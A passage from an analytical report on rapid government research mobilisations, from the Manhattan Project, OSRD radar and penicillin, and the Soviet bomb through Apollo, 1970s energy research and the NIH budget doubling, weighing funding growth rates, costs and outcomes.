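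Gaseous diffusion works by pumping a uranium gas through a porous barrier, which the lighter molecules cross slightly more easily. Each pass enriches the uranium only slightly, so the plant has to repeat the process many times. The barrier needed millions of microscopic holes per square inch and had to resist corrosion by the gas. When construction of the main building began in September 1943, nobody had made a barrier that was good enough.

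The third method, making plutonium in reactors at Hanford, avoided isotope separation, but the chemical plants that extracted the plutonium used a laboratory process scaled up about a billionfold.

One reason to pursue several methods is to reduce the chance that all of them fail. Suppose that each has a 50% chance of working in time, and that the outcomes are independent. The chance that at least one works is then

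1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%

In this invented example, the third route adds only 12.5 percentage points, which would rarely be worth hundreds of millions of dollars in peacetime. It was easier to justify when officials believed Germany might get the bomb first. Parallel routes give no protection against a failure they all share. For example, if a fast chain reaction had not worked as the theorists expected, every plant would have been useless.

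The uranium enrichment methods were most useful in combination. By the summer of 1944, the electromagnetic plant was producing too little, and the diffusion plant still lacked a reliable barrier. Groves decided to use several methods in sequence, so that one plant would enrich the uranium slightly and the next would enrich it further.

The new first stage was liquid thermal diffusion, in which uranium isotopes separate slightly between a hot wall and a cold one. The Manhattan Project's leaders had rejected the method, but Philip Abelson had kept working on it for the US Navy. In April 1944 Oppenheimer, now the director of Los Alamos, suggested using it. That September Groves gave a contractor 90 days to bring a plant with 2,142 columns into operation, whereas Abelson's plant had 100. The project was fortunate that the Navy had continued to fund the work.

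### Building before the designs were settled

The Manhattan Project overlapped stages that a manufacturer ordinarily completes one after another: testing a process in the laboratory, running it in a small pilot plant, and building a factory. When the Chicago scientists could not agree on a reactor design in October 1942, Groves gave them a week to decide and told them that even a wrong decision was better than none.

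The electromagnetic plant had the most ambitious schedule. In January 1943, while the equipment's design was still changing, Groves demanded that the first unit, an oval of 96 tanks called a racetrack, be running by 1 July. Builders broke ground in February, and the designers finalised the plans in March. Construction soon moved faster than the engineers could produce blueprints.

The haste caused expensive failures. When operators tried to start the first racetrack that autumn, tanks leaked and moved out of line, welds failed, and rust and sediment in the cooling oil short-circuited the magnets. Groves shut it down in December and sent the magnet coils back to the manufacturer. The second had many of the same faults, and the first four racetracks did not run together until April 1944, four months late.

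Nobody can know whether the project saved time by skipping the pilot plant, because nobody built the full plant the slower way. A pilot plant would probably have revealed the dirty oil and bad welds, but it would also have taken months to build. The four-month delay that resulted from skipping it might well be shorter than a pilot stage would have been.

The plutonium programme was more cautious. DuPont built a smaller reactor and separation plant, X-10, at Oak Ridge before it built the main plants at Hanford. Gosling describes X-10, although he also writes that the project eliminated the pilot stage entirely. X-10 cost about 1% of the total budget. It began running in November 1943 and helped engineers choose the final chemical process. It also supplied Los Alamos with plutonium samples many months before Hanford could.

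The first large reactor at Hanford started up in September 1944, but its power began to fall after three hours and the next day it stopped completely. The cause was xenon-135, a by-product of fission that absorbs neutrons. DuPont's engineers had installed many more uranium tubes than the original design needed, although some scientists had complained that this was too cautious. The extra tubes let operators raise the reactor's power enough to overcome the xenon. Without them, the project might have had to rebuild the reactor when it was already radioactive.

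Even with a generous budget, the project had to let uranium from a reactor sit for weeks until its radioactivity fell far enough for chemical separation. Workers broke ground for the first Hanford reactor's water-cooling plant in August 1943, and Los Alamos received its first Hanford plutonium in February 1945, more than 17 months later.

### Priority over other users

Wartime factories had more orders than they could fill, so money alone could not buy scarce materials. The government gave projects priority ratings that determined which orders came first. Within two days of taking charge in September 1942, Groves had secured a higher rating, which Ord identifies as AA-1.

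The project also found substitutes for scarce materials. The Army could not get enough copper for the project's magnet coils, so it borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the US Treasury and used that instead.

Labour had a separate priority system. The Manhattan District was the first employer to which the US Employment Service sent job applicants before offering them any other work. It later received the top labour priority nationwide. When it still could not find enough machinists and toolmakers, the War Manpower Commission forced other war industries to release theirs, over the employers' protests. Employers also lent the District electricians for 90 days.

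Workers also faced controls on leaving. Employers refused a certificate of availability to anyone who quit while still needed. Without one, a worker could not, in principle, take another job for 60 days. Judging by the turnover figures, this did not stop many people.

These powers make the project's growth hard to compare with growth in an open market. Groves could hire quickly partly because the government could take workers and materials from other uses without outbidding everyone else. Other war programmes lost those workers and materials, and that loss does not appear in the project's accounts.

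### Secrecy and the overrun

Congress exercised very little control over the money. Stine reports that the Secretary of War discouraged members of Congress from asking about the project or visiting its sites. In February 1944, congressional leaders gave the War Department what she calls essentially a "blank check", even though they knew almost nothing about the work. By the end of that month the project had spent about $490 million, nearly all of the $500 million itemised in Bush's December 1942 plan.

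Gosling describes secrecy as a blessing in disguise, because Groves could make decisions with little regard for ordinary politics as long as the White House supported him. He could choose sites, cancel methods and expand plants without defending each decision in public. But secrecy also caused frustrating delays at Los Alamos, which had to order supplies through a system that concealed what the laboratory was doing.

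An early estimate put the Manhattan Project's cost for 1942 to 1944 at about $148 million, but the project spent $1.3 billion in those years, nearly nine times as much. Stine compares the estimate with the final cost of $2.2 billion, which is 15 times as much but covers two more years.

Some of the overrun came from new scientific results. In July 1943, Oppenheimer warned that a bomb would need three times as much uranium-235 or plutonium as previously estimated. In response, Groves doubled the size of the electromagnetic plant. Redesigns, repairs and the decision to keep funding several methods also added to the cost.

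The contract terms also made it easier to spend quickly. Many contractors worked for their costs plus a fixed fee, and DuPont accepted a fee of one dollar. Since the government paid for any redesign, a contractor lost little by starting before the plans were final. A fixed-price contract would have given it good reason to wait.

### The plutonium problem

Los Alamos first planned to use a gun-type design for both uranium and plutonium bombs. A gun-type bomb fires one piece of the material into another, and together they exceed the critical mass. If a stray neutron starts the chain reaction before the two pieces meet, which physicists call predetonation, the material heats up and blows itself apart with only a small explosion.

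Plutonium made in a reactor emitted too many stray neutrons for a gun-type bomb. Some of the plutonium-239 absorbs an extra neutron in the reactor and becomes plutonium-240, which often splits spontaneously. Chemists could not practically remove it, because it is another isotope of the same element. Seaborg had warned that this might happen, and in 1944 measurements on plutonium from X-10 confirmed it. No gun could bring the pieces together fast enough, so the project abandoned the plutonium gun on 17 July 1944.

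This threatened to make Hanford, which took a fifth of the budget, useless for the war. The only alternative was implosion, in which explosives surround a ball of plutonium that is below the critical mass and squeeze it from all sides. This makes the plutonium critical much faster than a gun could. But the explosion has to be almost perfectly symmetrical, and nobody had done anything like it before.

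Los Alamos already had a small, low-priority implosion programme. Seth Neddermeyer had been running tests since 1943 but had not achieved a symmetrical result. Von Neumann visited late that year and argued that a faster implosion would be more symmetrical and need less plutonium. Oppenheimer then put Kistiakowsky, an explosives expert, to work on the method. After the July decision, Oppenheimer reorganised the whole laboratory, creating one division for the bomb's design and another for its explosives.

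In August 1944, Groves told the Army's Chief of Staff that a uranium gun bomb would be ready by 1 August 1945 but that implosion bombs depended on further experiments. The laboratory approved an implosion design in March 1945 and tested it successfully in New Mexico on 16 July, a day less than a year after it abandoned the plutonium gun design.

The laboratory solved this problem while the project's total spending was falling, from a monthly average of $82 million in the second half of 1944 to $61 million in the first half of 1945. Earlier spending mattered because it paid for the laboratory, Hanford and the X-10 samples that revealed the fault in time. But once the problem was clear, the limiting resource was a small group of scientists and engineers, and most of the budget was still going to other things.

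If implosion had failed, the United States would still have had one uranium bomb by August 1945 and one or two more by the end of the year. Ord adds that the project may have been lucky not to learn sooner how severe the plutonium-240 problem was, because it might then have abandoned plutonium altogether.

### After the surrender

Spending had already fallen by 61% between August 1944 and August 1945, when the United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima and a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki. Most of the construction was finished, and the plants cost less to run than to build.

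Japan's surrender brought a second decline. Groves shut the thermal diffusion plant on 9 September 1945, less than a year after ordering it. That month he put the first-stage racetracks of the electromagnetic plant on standby, because the gaseous diffusion plant could now do their work more efficiently. Hanford kept its three reactors running but closed one of its two chemical separation areas. More than 10,000 employees left around the end of the war, and the workforce kept shrinking until late 1946.

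Wellerstein attributes the slump partly to uncertainty about the programme's future while Congress argued over who should control it. In August 1946, President Truman signed the law creating a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, which took over on 1 January 1947. In its last year under the Army, the project still spent an average of $23 million a month, about as much as in June 1943.

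## Other wartime programmes and the Soviet bomb, 1940–1949

The Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), a civilian agency, ran the research behind the atomic bomb until May 1943, alongside dozens of other programmes. By then it had signed more than 100 fission contracts, worth $19 million in total, according to Gross and Sampat (2022) in *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*. It had also spent $28 million on radar. The Army then took over the bomb project, and the OSRD kept most of the rest of American wartime science.

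### Research by contract

The OSRD grew out of the National Defense Research Committee, which began in June 1940 with eight members. Until then, the federal government had paid for very little research outside its own laboratories, except in agriculture. The committee bought research from universities and companies instead of doing it itself, and the OSRD continued this when it absorbed the committee a year later and added military medicine. At its peak, the OSRD had about 1,500 people, who directed the work of tens of thousands of scientists elsewhere.

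Its budget rose from $6.2 million in the 1940–41 fiscal year to $39.6 million in 1941–42 and $142.5 million in 1942–43. That is a 23-fold rise in two years, or a doubling every 5.3 months, which easily meets the threshold for a mobilisation. By mid-1946 it had spent $536 million, about a quarter of what the Manhattan Project cost.

Gross and Sampat describe the OSRD's cumulative spending as ten to a hundred times what the whole federal government had invested in research before the war. If the pre-war figure is for a single year, the increase in yearly spending was several times smaller.

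Speed depended on the contracts as well as the budget. At the OSRD, a section of civilian specialists, often working with military officers, drafted a proposal and suggested who should do the work. The committee voted on proposals every week, and Vannevar Bush, who ran the agency, made the final decision. The OSRD could then send a letter of intent, and contractors usually started weeks or months before anyone signed a contract. Under the contract, they had to study a problem and report by a certain date, but they could choose the method. Contracts typically ran for about six months, with an informal understanding that the OSRD would extend them if the work went well.

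Patents caused more trouble, because the first contracts let the government decide who would own any invention, and several companies refused to sign. The OSRD then offered companies the first right to patent their inventions, while the government kept a free licence for military use. The OSRD kept the stricter terms for medicine and for large university laboratories that it had equipped.

Scientists were scarcer than money. By October 1941, two months before the United States entered the war, OSRD research already involved 78% of the country's leading physicists and 52% of its leading chemists. The agency therefore ranked its projects to decide which should get the best people. It also favoured institutions that needed the fewest new staff and buildings, which concentrated the work. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) alone received 23% of the contract money.

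### The Radiation Laboratory

Physicists understood the principle of radar before the war, in which a transmitter sends out radio waves and a receiver picks up those that bounce back from a ship or aircraft. A microwave set could fit inside an aircraft, because the short wavelength allows a small antenna to form a narrow beam, but existing microwave equipment was too primitive for combat.

In autumn 1940 a British mission led by Henry Tizard brought the Americans the missing part, a compact generator of powerful microwaves called the cavity magnetron. The committee chose MIT for a new laboratory because it had a few scientists with microwave experience, could attract more, and was close to an airport and the sea for testing. The Radiation Laboratory, whose name disguised its purpose, started work on 10 November 1940, several months before MIT had a final contract.

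The laboratory began with about 20 scientists and grew to nearly 4,000 people. That is 7.6 doublings in at most 57 months, the time until the war ended, so staff numbers doubled at least once every 7.5 months on average. Results came quickly at first. The laboratory was testing radar sets from MIT's roofs by January 1941, and in February the Army asked it to make experimental sets for aircraft.

Manufacturing then became the main bottleneck. Officials had expected to hand a working model to a company to produce in quantity, but few companies could make radar components, and those were busy with other war orders. Hundreds of subcontractors needed specifications, test equipment and trained engineers. Companies began sending engineers to the laboratory to learn about a device before building it, and the laboratory's scientists often followed the device through production. Some scientists then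 went to military bases and the front to train operators.

The work was also hard to divide. Someone proposed spreading it among several universities because the laboratory had become too large to run efficiently, but the committee refused, believing a split would be even less efficient. In Levin and Maas's terms, a radar system had a small surface area for its cost, because a change to one component affected the others. The laboratory mostly improved its designs one after another, whereas the bomb project pursued rival methods in parallel.

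By 1945 the military had bought more than $3 billion of radar equipment, more than the entire Manhattan Project cost. It spent about 28 times as much on this equipment as the OSRD spent on research at MIT, where its contracts totalled $106.8 million.

### Penicillin

The main discovery behind penicillin was already more than ten years old. Alexander Fleming had reported in 1929 that a *Penicillium* mould inhibited the growth of bacteria, and Howard Florey and Ernst Chain's laboratory at Oxford later purified the active substance. But the mould produced so little of it that Oxford could not make enough to test it properly on people, and British drug companies were too stretched by the war to help.

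Florey and Norman Heatley went to the United States in June 1941 and were soon working with a Department of Agriculture laboratory in Peoria, Illinois. *The Discovery of Penicillin* reports that two improvements there greatly raised the yield. Andrew Moyer suggested growing the mould in corn steep liquor, a waste product of starch manufacture that was plentiful in the Midwest. The researchers also found a new strain that produced six times as much penicillin as Fleming's. It came from a mouldy cantaloupe bought at a market.

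American industry knew how to grow moulds in bulk before anyone needed the technique for penicillin. *Antibiotic Resistance and the Biology of History* traces this knowledge to food manufacturing, where companies used moulds in large vats to make citric acid, as Pfizer had done since 1919. *What's in a Name?* instead credits the beer industry with the expertise behind deep-tank fermentation, the method that made large-scale penicillin production possible.

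The OSRD's medical committee paid for little of the work on penicillin. It had only about $25 million for all its research during the war, and the companies funded their own work on production. The committee contributed mainly by persuading reluctant companies such as Merck, Squibb and Pfizer to take part. It pooled technical information, obtained waivers from competition law so that the companies could cooperate, and organised the clinical tests. The War Production Board later recruited about 20 companies and helped them get materials and build plants.

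Gross and Sampat give the following output figures, and a typical patient needed about one million units:

| Date | Units per month | Patients that could be treated |
|---|---|---|
| 1941 | 10 million | 10 |
| 1942 | 40 million | 40 |
| December 1943 | 425 million | 425 |
| June 1944 | 117.5 billion | 117,500 |
| June 1945 | nearly 650 billion | nearly 650,000 |

The December 1943 figure of 425 patients a month is doubtful. Gross and Sampat also write that by 1943 there was enough penicillin for Allied troops and civilian demand, and 425 patients is far too few for that. Either the figure is too low or the supply became adequate later than they suggest. The June 1944 figure fits better with the aim, described in *Alexander Fleming*, of having enough penicillin for the D-Day landings that month.

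Measuring from 1942 to June 1944 and leaving out December 1943 is safer. Output rose about 2,900-fold, or 11.5 doublings, in 18 to 30 months, depending on when in 1942 the count starts. It therefore doubled every 1.6 to 2.6 months, about as fast as the Manhattan Project's spending did in 1943. The price of 100,000 units fell from $20 to under $1.

Output could grow this quickly because better strains and growing methods multiplied the yield of every new factory. Few of the remaining steps had to wait for a scientific discovery. British production rose more slowly because the country was short of workers and raw materials and was under air attack.

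The medical committee also backed an attempt to synthesise penicillin. Some scientists promised results within months, but the chemistry proved much harder than expected, and the committee ended the programme once fermentation had succeeded. The programme may have slowed production by fermentation, because companies had reason to hesitate before building plants that a synthetic process could soon make worthless, but there is little evidence that they did delay. The research helped chemists develop new penicillins in the 1950s.

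### Effects after the war

The OSRD wound down after the war, so economists can study whether a short burst of research money has lasting effects. Gross and Sampat (2020), in *America, Jump-started*, assembled records of 2,254 OSRD contracts with 461 contractors, worth $462 million, excluding cancelled and administrative contracts. They linked the contracts to 3,137 patented inventions and then to all American patents filed between 1930 and 1970.

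Their basic unit is a "cluster", meaning one field of technology in one county. For each cluster they calculated the share of patents filed between 1941 and 1948 that came from OSRD-funded work. They then estimated an equation of this form:

ln(patents) = β × ln(OSRD share) + cluster effect + year effect

The cluster effect controls for permanent differences between places and fields, and the year effect for national trends. Gross and Sampat estimated β separately for each year, so the estimates show how far clusters with more OSRD work pulled ahead over time.

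Before the war, clusters that later received a lot of OSRD work grew no faster than those that received less. The clusters with more OSRD work surged during the war, fell back when it ended and grew rapidly in the 1950s. Middlesex County in Massachusetts, home to MIT and Harvard, is an extreme example. Its communications patents rose almost 30-fold during the war, fell back to near their pre-war level afterwards, and by 1965 were more than ten times that level.

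Gross and Sampat report that, across the country, doubling a cluster's OSRD share was associated with 20% more patents by 1960 and 30% more by 1970. These percentages look slightly high. Their table for patents without government funding gives a coefficient of 0.221 for 1965 to 1970, which implies an increase of about 17% for a doubling (2^0.221 ≈ 1.17). They may have read the coefficient directly as a percentage, which exaggerates the effect. They also give two estimates of the gain by 1970 in the most heavily funded clusters, 40–50% in the introduction and 60% in the detailed results. All these estimates are positive, and in the abstract of the published version, *America, Jump-Started* (2023), they conclude that the effects lasted until at least the 1970s.

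Gross and Sampat controlled for later government-funded patents to test whether the effect came from continued Cold War military spending in the same places, and the effect hardly changed. It also did not come mainly from the original contractors or from patents that cited OSRD inventions. New companies formed in these clusters and others moved in, which suggests that firms benefited from being close to skilled workers and to one another.

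The OSRD chose contractors for how fast they could deliver rather than at random, so places like Middlesex might have gained most from the post-war electronics boom even without its money. The similar pre-war trends are reassuring but do not rule this out. The gains also occurred only in counties already in the top 5% for patents in the 1930s, so the results give no reason to expect the same money to create a cluster from nothing.

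It is also unclear how much of the growth was new. Patenting fell after the war in clusters with little OSRD work, so some inventors and companies may have moved. Gross and Sampat looked for a national effect by comparing American patents with British and French ones. In the technologies with the most OSRD funding, American patenting rose over 40% more than foreign patenting, relative to fields with no OSRD patents. This comparison accounts for war damage that reduced British and French patenting equally across all fields, but not for greater damage to their electronics industries.

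### The Soviet bomb

The Soviet atomic programme was tiny for most of the war. Ord puts it at about 20 scientists and 30 support staff in 1943, when the Manhattan Project was hiring tens of thousands. It was this small even though Soviet leaders knew by early 1942 that Britain, the United States and Germany were all working on a bomb. In September 1941 John Cairncross, a British civil servant spying for Moscow, had sent them a summary of the MAUD report, at about the time American scientists learned of its contents.

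They expanded the programme in response, but only slightly by American standards. The large increase came immediately after the United States bombed Hiroshima in August 1945. Ord argues that one of the most important secrets about the bomb was that it could work at all. A government that pays for a failed programme gets nothing back, so it should fund one only if

probability of success > cost ÷ value of success

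If a bomb is worth three times its cost to a government, the programme is worthwhile only when the chance of success is above one in three. Officials who put the chance at 20% would refuse, but they would agree once someone else had exploded a bomb. After Hiroshima, governments could also judge from the American programme roughly how large an effort was necessary.

This explanation is persuasive but hard to separate from two others. The war ended within days of Hiroshima, freeing Soviet workers and factories for other uses. The bombing also showed that a likely rival had the weapon. Soviet leaders would probably have expanded the programme for either reason, even if their scientists had already been certain that a bomb would work.

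Spies helped with the technical problems. In March 1943 they corrected the Soviet mistake about reactor design and revealed that reactors could make plutonium for a bomb. Igor Kurchatov, who led the Soviet programme, said in 1944 that his latest batch of documents ran to about 3,000 pages. In October 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist who worked at Los Alamos, supplied a very detailed account of the implosion design.

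The US government published some of the information itself. The Smyth Report, released on 12 August 1945, described isotope separation and the production of plutonium but left out implosion. A sentence in the first edition accidentally mentioned reactor poisoning, the problem that had stopped the first large reactor at Hanford. Officials deleted it from the next edition, and Soviet readers who compared the two editions realised that the sentence must be important.

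Ord reports that historians often credit espionage with speeding up the Soviet bomb by one to two years. Richard Rhodes gives the higher estimate, reasoning that without spies the Soviets would have learned about plutonium in August 1945 instead of March 1943. A programme of 50 people could not have made full use of those extra 29 months, so two years seems high for that discovery alone.

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. The Americans had taken about two and a half years from Roosevelt's final approval to their first test. So the Soviets took longer after fully committing to a bomb, even though they knew it was possible and had much of the design.

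A shortage of uranium was one of the things that slowed the Soviet bomb project. A graphite reactor needed about 50 tonnes, far more than the Soviets had in 1943. By the end of the war the United States and Britain controlled about 90% of the world's high-grade ore. According to Kurchatov, uranium that Soviet forces seized in Germany brought forward their first plutonium reactor by about a year. With stolen designs the Soviets could avoid repeating experiments, but they still had to find ore, build reactors and wait for the reactors to produce plutonium.

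Other countries took longer still. Britain, which had taken part in the Manhattan Project, tested a bomb in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. All three knew from 1945 that a bomb was possible, so the differences between them must come mostly from when they committed to building one and what resources they had.

### The programmes people forget

Famous wartime programmes are a biased sample, because people remember successes more often than failures. If 10 of 20 programmes succeeded, and historians remembered nine of the successes but only two of the failures, the remembered programmes would have a success rate of 9 in 11, or 82%, instead of the true 50%.

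The bias is worse if officials draw only on the most famous case. Gross and Sampat (2023), in *Calls for new Manhattan Projects overlook crucial aspects*, argue that the OSRD as a whole is a better guide to some modern research problems than the Manhattan Project. One advantage is that its records cover failed projects as well as successful ones. But much of the narrative history comes from people who helped run the OSRD and had their own views about post-war science policy.

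The OSRD's search for a malaria drug shows how a large programme can miss its original goal. Japan's capture of Java in 1942 cut off nearly all the American supply of quinine, the standard treatment. The medical committee spent more on its malaria division than on any other. It supported work to synthesise compounds and test them, over 14,000 in animals and 80 in people. The search produced chloroquine, which became a major treatment after the war but came too late for the soldiers it was meant to protect. They took atabrine, which was already on sale before the war. The programme still helped by establishing in 1943 that atabrine was safe and effective, and malaria cases fell sharply the next year.

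Germany's V-2, a long-range rocket, was a much more expensive disappointment, costing more than the Manhattan Project. Germany fired roughly 3,000 from September 1944, each carrying about a tonne of explosive. Together they had about a quarter of the explosive power of the Hiroshima bomb, and they did not change the course of the war.

Bush had faced a similar choice and gave the atomic bomb priority over advanced rockets because he thought the bomb was more likely to be ready in time. He was right, but the bomb could easily have come too late. If implosion had failed and uranium enrichment had taken six months longer, the Manhattan Project would also have produced no usable weapon before Japan surrendered or the Allies invaded.

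The V-2 also came to look less like a failure after the war. American and Soviet engineers studied captured rockets, and by 1960 both countries had missiles that could carry a nuclear weapon between continents.

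## Apollo, energy research, the NIH doubling and Operation Warp Speed, 1961–2021

Missiles developed from V-2 research could also put objects into orbit. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, and Congress responded by creating NASA. Officials began discussing a Moon programme in 1960, but Stine reports that Congress agreed to pay for it only in 1961, after the Soviet Union put the first person into space.

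### Apollo

Apollo had no equivalent of the discovery of fission, so its commitment lag depends on the starting event. The lag was about three and a half years from Sputnik, but only a few months from Yuri Gagarin's flight in April 1961. Neither was a scientific breakthrough, because engineers already understood how to reach orbit. In Levin and Maas's terms, Apollo was probably "on the runway" when Congress funded it.

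Apollo cost $19.4 billion in the money of the time, from the first studies in fiscal 1960 to the programme's end in 1973. Another NASA estimate is higher, at $25.4 billion, perhaps because it includes later missions that reused Apollo spacecraft. Spending peaked at $3.0 billion in fiscal 1966, about five years after the decision to go to the Moon.

Apollo's doubling time is uncertain because the programme started from almost nothing. If its annual spending had been $100 million in 1961, it would have doubled every 12 months to reach its peak. If it had been $10 million, it would have doubled every 7 months. Both starting figures are hypothetical. With either one, spending grew more than tenfold, but it took about three times as long to peak as the Manhattan Project's did.

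Most of the money bought hardware. The Saturn V rockets cost $6.4 billion, a third of the total, and the two spacecraft that carried the astronauts cost another $5.9 billion. Separate teams could develop these vehicles at the same time, but the vehicles also had to work together, and NASA had to test them in flight before it could attempt a landing. This probably helps explain why spending peaked at least three years before the first landing. Apollo 11 landed in July 1969, eight years after the decision to go to the Moon, and the sixth and last landing was in December 1972.

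Stine puts Apollo's peak share of GDP at 0.4%, while Berg and Ho give 0.8%. Counting all of NASA's spending explains only about half of this gap. NASA would have had to spend about $6 billion in 1966 to reach 0.8%, but Stine reports $4.5 billion.

Accounting differences may explain some of the missing $1.5 billion. Stine's source for Apollo lists appropriations, the sums Congress votes each year, and an agency can spend more than a year's appropriation if it has money left from earlier years. Her NASA total may also leave out some running costs. The 0.4% figure is the better comparison with the Manhattan Project because it also covers a single project.

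### Energy research after 1973

Until 1973, most federal energy research was on nuclear power. After the Arab oil embargo that year, Congress merged the Atomic Energy Commission's research with other energy programmes, and in 1977 it combined them with about 50 more offices in a new Department of Energy. President Carter called the effort the "moral equivalent of war".

Spending on energy research peaked at 0.1% of GDP, well below wartime levels. It probably rose much less than tenfold, because the new agencies inherited a large nuclear programme. From 1974 to 2008, excluding the six peak years, it averaged $2.7 billion a year in 2008 dollars, about 40% of the peak rate.

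Funding for most energy research at the US Department of Energy dropped steadily through the 1980s, along with the price of oil. The Iranian Revolution of 1979 had caused a second energy crisis, but a recession then reduced demand, and by 1986 oil was much cheaper.

The Synthetic Fuels Corporation is the best-known energy programme to close. Congress created it in 1980 to support large plants for making substitutes for oil and gas, such as fuels made from coal. Companies would not build these plants alone because the technical, environmental and financial risks were too high. The corporation closed in 1986, which Stine attributes to lower energy prices, environmental problems, administrative difficulties and the Reagan administration's lack of support.

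A synthetic fuel plant that works as designed can still fail if the price of oil drops. A plant that makes fuel for $50 a barrel earns $10 a barrel when oil costs $60, but loses $20 a barrel when oil falls to $30. Apollo did not face this risk because NASA did not have to sell Moon landings at a profit. Some critics also thought the large energy demonstration projects of the period were too elaborate and had too little connection to existing research or the market.

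Oil prices rose substantially from 2004 to 2008, but energy research funding did not increase as it had in the 1970s. In January 2009 a member of the House introduced a bill called the New Manhattan Project for Energy Independence. It had seven technical aims, including cheaper alternative vehicles, a large solar plant, treatment of radioactive waste and nuclear fusion. The House rejected a version of it in June by 256 votes to 172.

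### Threat, goal and customer

Stine compares the atomic, lunar and energy programmes by funding, perceived threat, clarity of goal, and customer. The Manhattan Project and Apollo were both responses to a military or political rival. The energy crisis was mainly an economic threat, and climate change, which later became another reason for energy research, is gradual and long-term.

NASA listed five goals for Apollo, including scientific exploration of the Moon and American pre-eminence in space, but Stine describes the Moon landing as a "clear and singular" goal. The landing stood out because anyone could tell whether it had happened, and the other four goals did not conflict with it. The energy programme's aims often did conflict. For example, making fuel from coal would diversify the supply, but it could also cause more pollution and cost more than oil.

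The customer matters because it decides what counts as finished. The government wanted an atomic bomb and a Moon landing for itself and could accept almost any price, but private companies and households had to choose to buy the new energy technologies. Some experts therefore thought that regulation or financial incentives would do more than research to get them adopted. Others replied that existing technologies were not good enough and that companies would not develop better ones without public money.

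Stine's criteria explain the contrast between Apollo and energy research well, but meeting them does not guarantee success. The wartime search for a malaria drug had an urgent threat, a clear goal and the armed forces as its customer, but its main discovery came too late for the war. None of the criteria covers whether the science is ready. The criteria also somewhat overstate the value of clear goals, because success is easier to recognise in a programme that has one.

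### The NIH doubling

In 1998 a bipartisan group in Congress wanted to double the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, over ten years. The Clinton administration chose five years instead, and the Bush administration completed the doubling in 2003. Freeman and Van Reenen (2009) used this case in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* to study how a sudden funding increase affects a research system.

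The NIH budget rose from about $14 billion to $27 billion in five years, a rate of one doubling every 5.3 years. That is far too slow to count as a mobilisation, but it was very fast for the agency. Adjusted for consumer prices, the budget grew 76% over the five years, compared with 40% in the previous decade.

After the doubling, the NIH budget rose only 3% in 2004 and 2.2% in 2005, and hardly changed in the next two years. By 2007 it bought about 11% less biomedical research than it had at its peak.

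The standard NIH grant, the R01, pays for a scientist and a small team. Many biologists need one to run their own laboratory or get a permanent job. Freeman and Van Reenen's figures for R01 and equivalent grants show what happened to applicants:

| | 1998 | 2003 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-time applicants: applications | 6,817 | 8,377 | 9,399 |
| First-time applicants: awards | 1,545 | 1,720 | 1,384 |
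| First-time applicants: success rate | 22.7% | 20.5% | 14.7% |
| Previously funded applicants: applications | 13,666 | 16,325 | 19,822 |
| Previously funded applicants: awards | 4,782 | 5,730 | 4,677 |
| Previously funded applicants: success rate | 35.0% | 35.1% | 23.6% |

(The first-time figures for 1998 come from their appendix. Their main table gives 1,484 awards, which the appendix lists under 1997.)

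In 2006 the NIH made about 4% fewer of these awards than in 1998, although its budget was nearly twice as large in cash terms. One reason is that grants had become bigger. Between 1997 and 2003, the average award for a new project rose 59%, from $217,348 to $345,426, while the number of such awards rose only 30%. When the budget stopped growing, the agency at first protected the size of its grants and awarded fewer of them.

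Scientists responded to their worse chances by applying more often. If a proposal has a 24% chance of success, roughly the rate for new projects in 2003, then one application gives a 24% chance of a grant. At the 2006 rate of 16%, two independent applications give

1 − 0.84² ≈ 29%

A scientist who wrote two proposals in 2006 therefore had only a slightly better chance of funding than one who wrote a single proposal in 2003. Writing more proposals made sense for anyone trying to keep a laboratory open, but it lowered everyone's success rate and gave reviewers more to read. The average number of submissions for each new award rose from 1.7 in 2003 to 2.1 in 2007. Fewer scientists succeeded at the first attempt, and each further attempt could delay a project by perhaps a year.

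Making grants larger did not solve this problem. The National Science Foundation, which funds most other academic science, raised its average award by 72% between 1997 and 2006, partly so that scientists would spend less time writing proposals. But the number of proposals per successful scientist rose from 1.7 to 2.2.

### Young researchers

Much of the burden fell on postdocs, researchers with doctorates who hold temporary jobs in someone else's laboratory. A laboratory can hire postdocs within months of receiving a grant, but universities create permanent posts slowly. During the doubling, the number of postdocs in biology grew 18% and the number of senior life-science faculty grew 13%, but neither group grew afterwards. About three-quarters of postdocs found academic jobs in the 1970s, but only 20–30% could expect academic research posts in the 2000s.

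This imbalance predated the doubling. The number of postdocs had been rising quickly since the early 1980s. The average age at which scientists won their first R01 had also been rising, from 35.2 in 1970 to 42.9 in 2005. Freeman and Van Reenen blame the longer trend for most of the imbalance, but they criticise the NIH for not using the extra money to improve young scientists' prospects.

They explain the problem with an equation that economists also use for investment in machinery:

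K(t) = I(t) + (1 − δ) × K(t − 1)

K is the number of working researchers, I is the number who enter each year, and δ is the share who leave each year. A hypothetical field with 1,000 researchers, of whom 5% leave each year, needs 50 entrants a year to stay the same size.

Suppose the government wants a field to grow from 1,000 to 2,000 researchers in five years, a net gain of 200 a year. Because the field must also replace people who leave, it needs 250 entrants in the first year and 290 in the fifth. Once it reaches 2,000, it needs only 100 a year to replace leavers, so openings for newcomers fall by almost two-thirds even though nobody has cut the field. If the same expansion took 20 years, the field would need about 148 entrants in the last year, and the later drop to 100 would be much smaller.

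Freeman and Van Reenen also assume that doubling the speed of change more than doubles the cost of disruption. If each year's cost is proportional to the square of the number of people added, adding 200 people a year for five years costs four times as much in total as adding 50 a year for 20 years. They therefore recommend raising research budgets slowly and steadily.

Whether that advice is sound depends on how much a delay matters. The NIH had no deadline, so a slower increase would probably have lost little. In 1942, with the war under way, the Manhattan Project could not have spread its growth over 20 years to make the adjustment easier for its employees.

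The evidence that more funding raised scientific output is weak. Freeman and Van Reenen cite work by Sachs, who found that American biomedical publications grew at a steady rate after 1999, with no obvious jump. They also cite a 2007 study by Jacob and Lefgren, who compared scientists who narrowly won an NIH grant between 1980 and 2000 with those who narrowly missed one. Winning made only a small difference to how much scientists published, though the difference was larger for younger scientists.

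Neither result shows that the money was wasted. Publication counts don't measure quality, and no one knows what would have happened without the doubling. Jacob and Lefgren's comparison also covers only borderline proposals, and some rejected applicants may have found funding elsewhere. But the increase was nearly $13 billion a year, and its effect on output is surprisingly hard to see.

### Higher pay or more research

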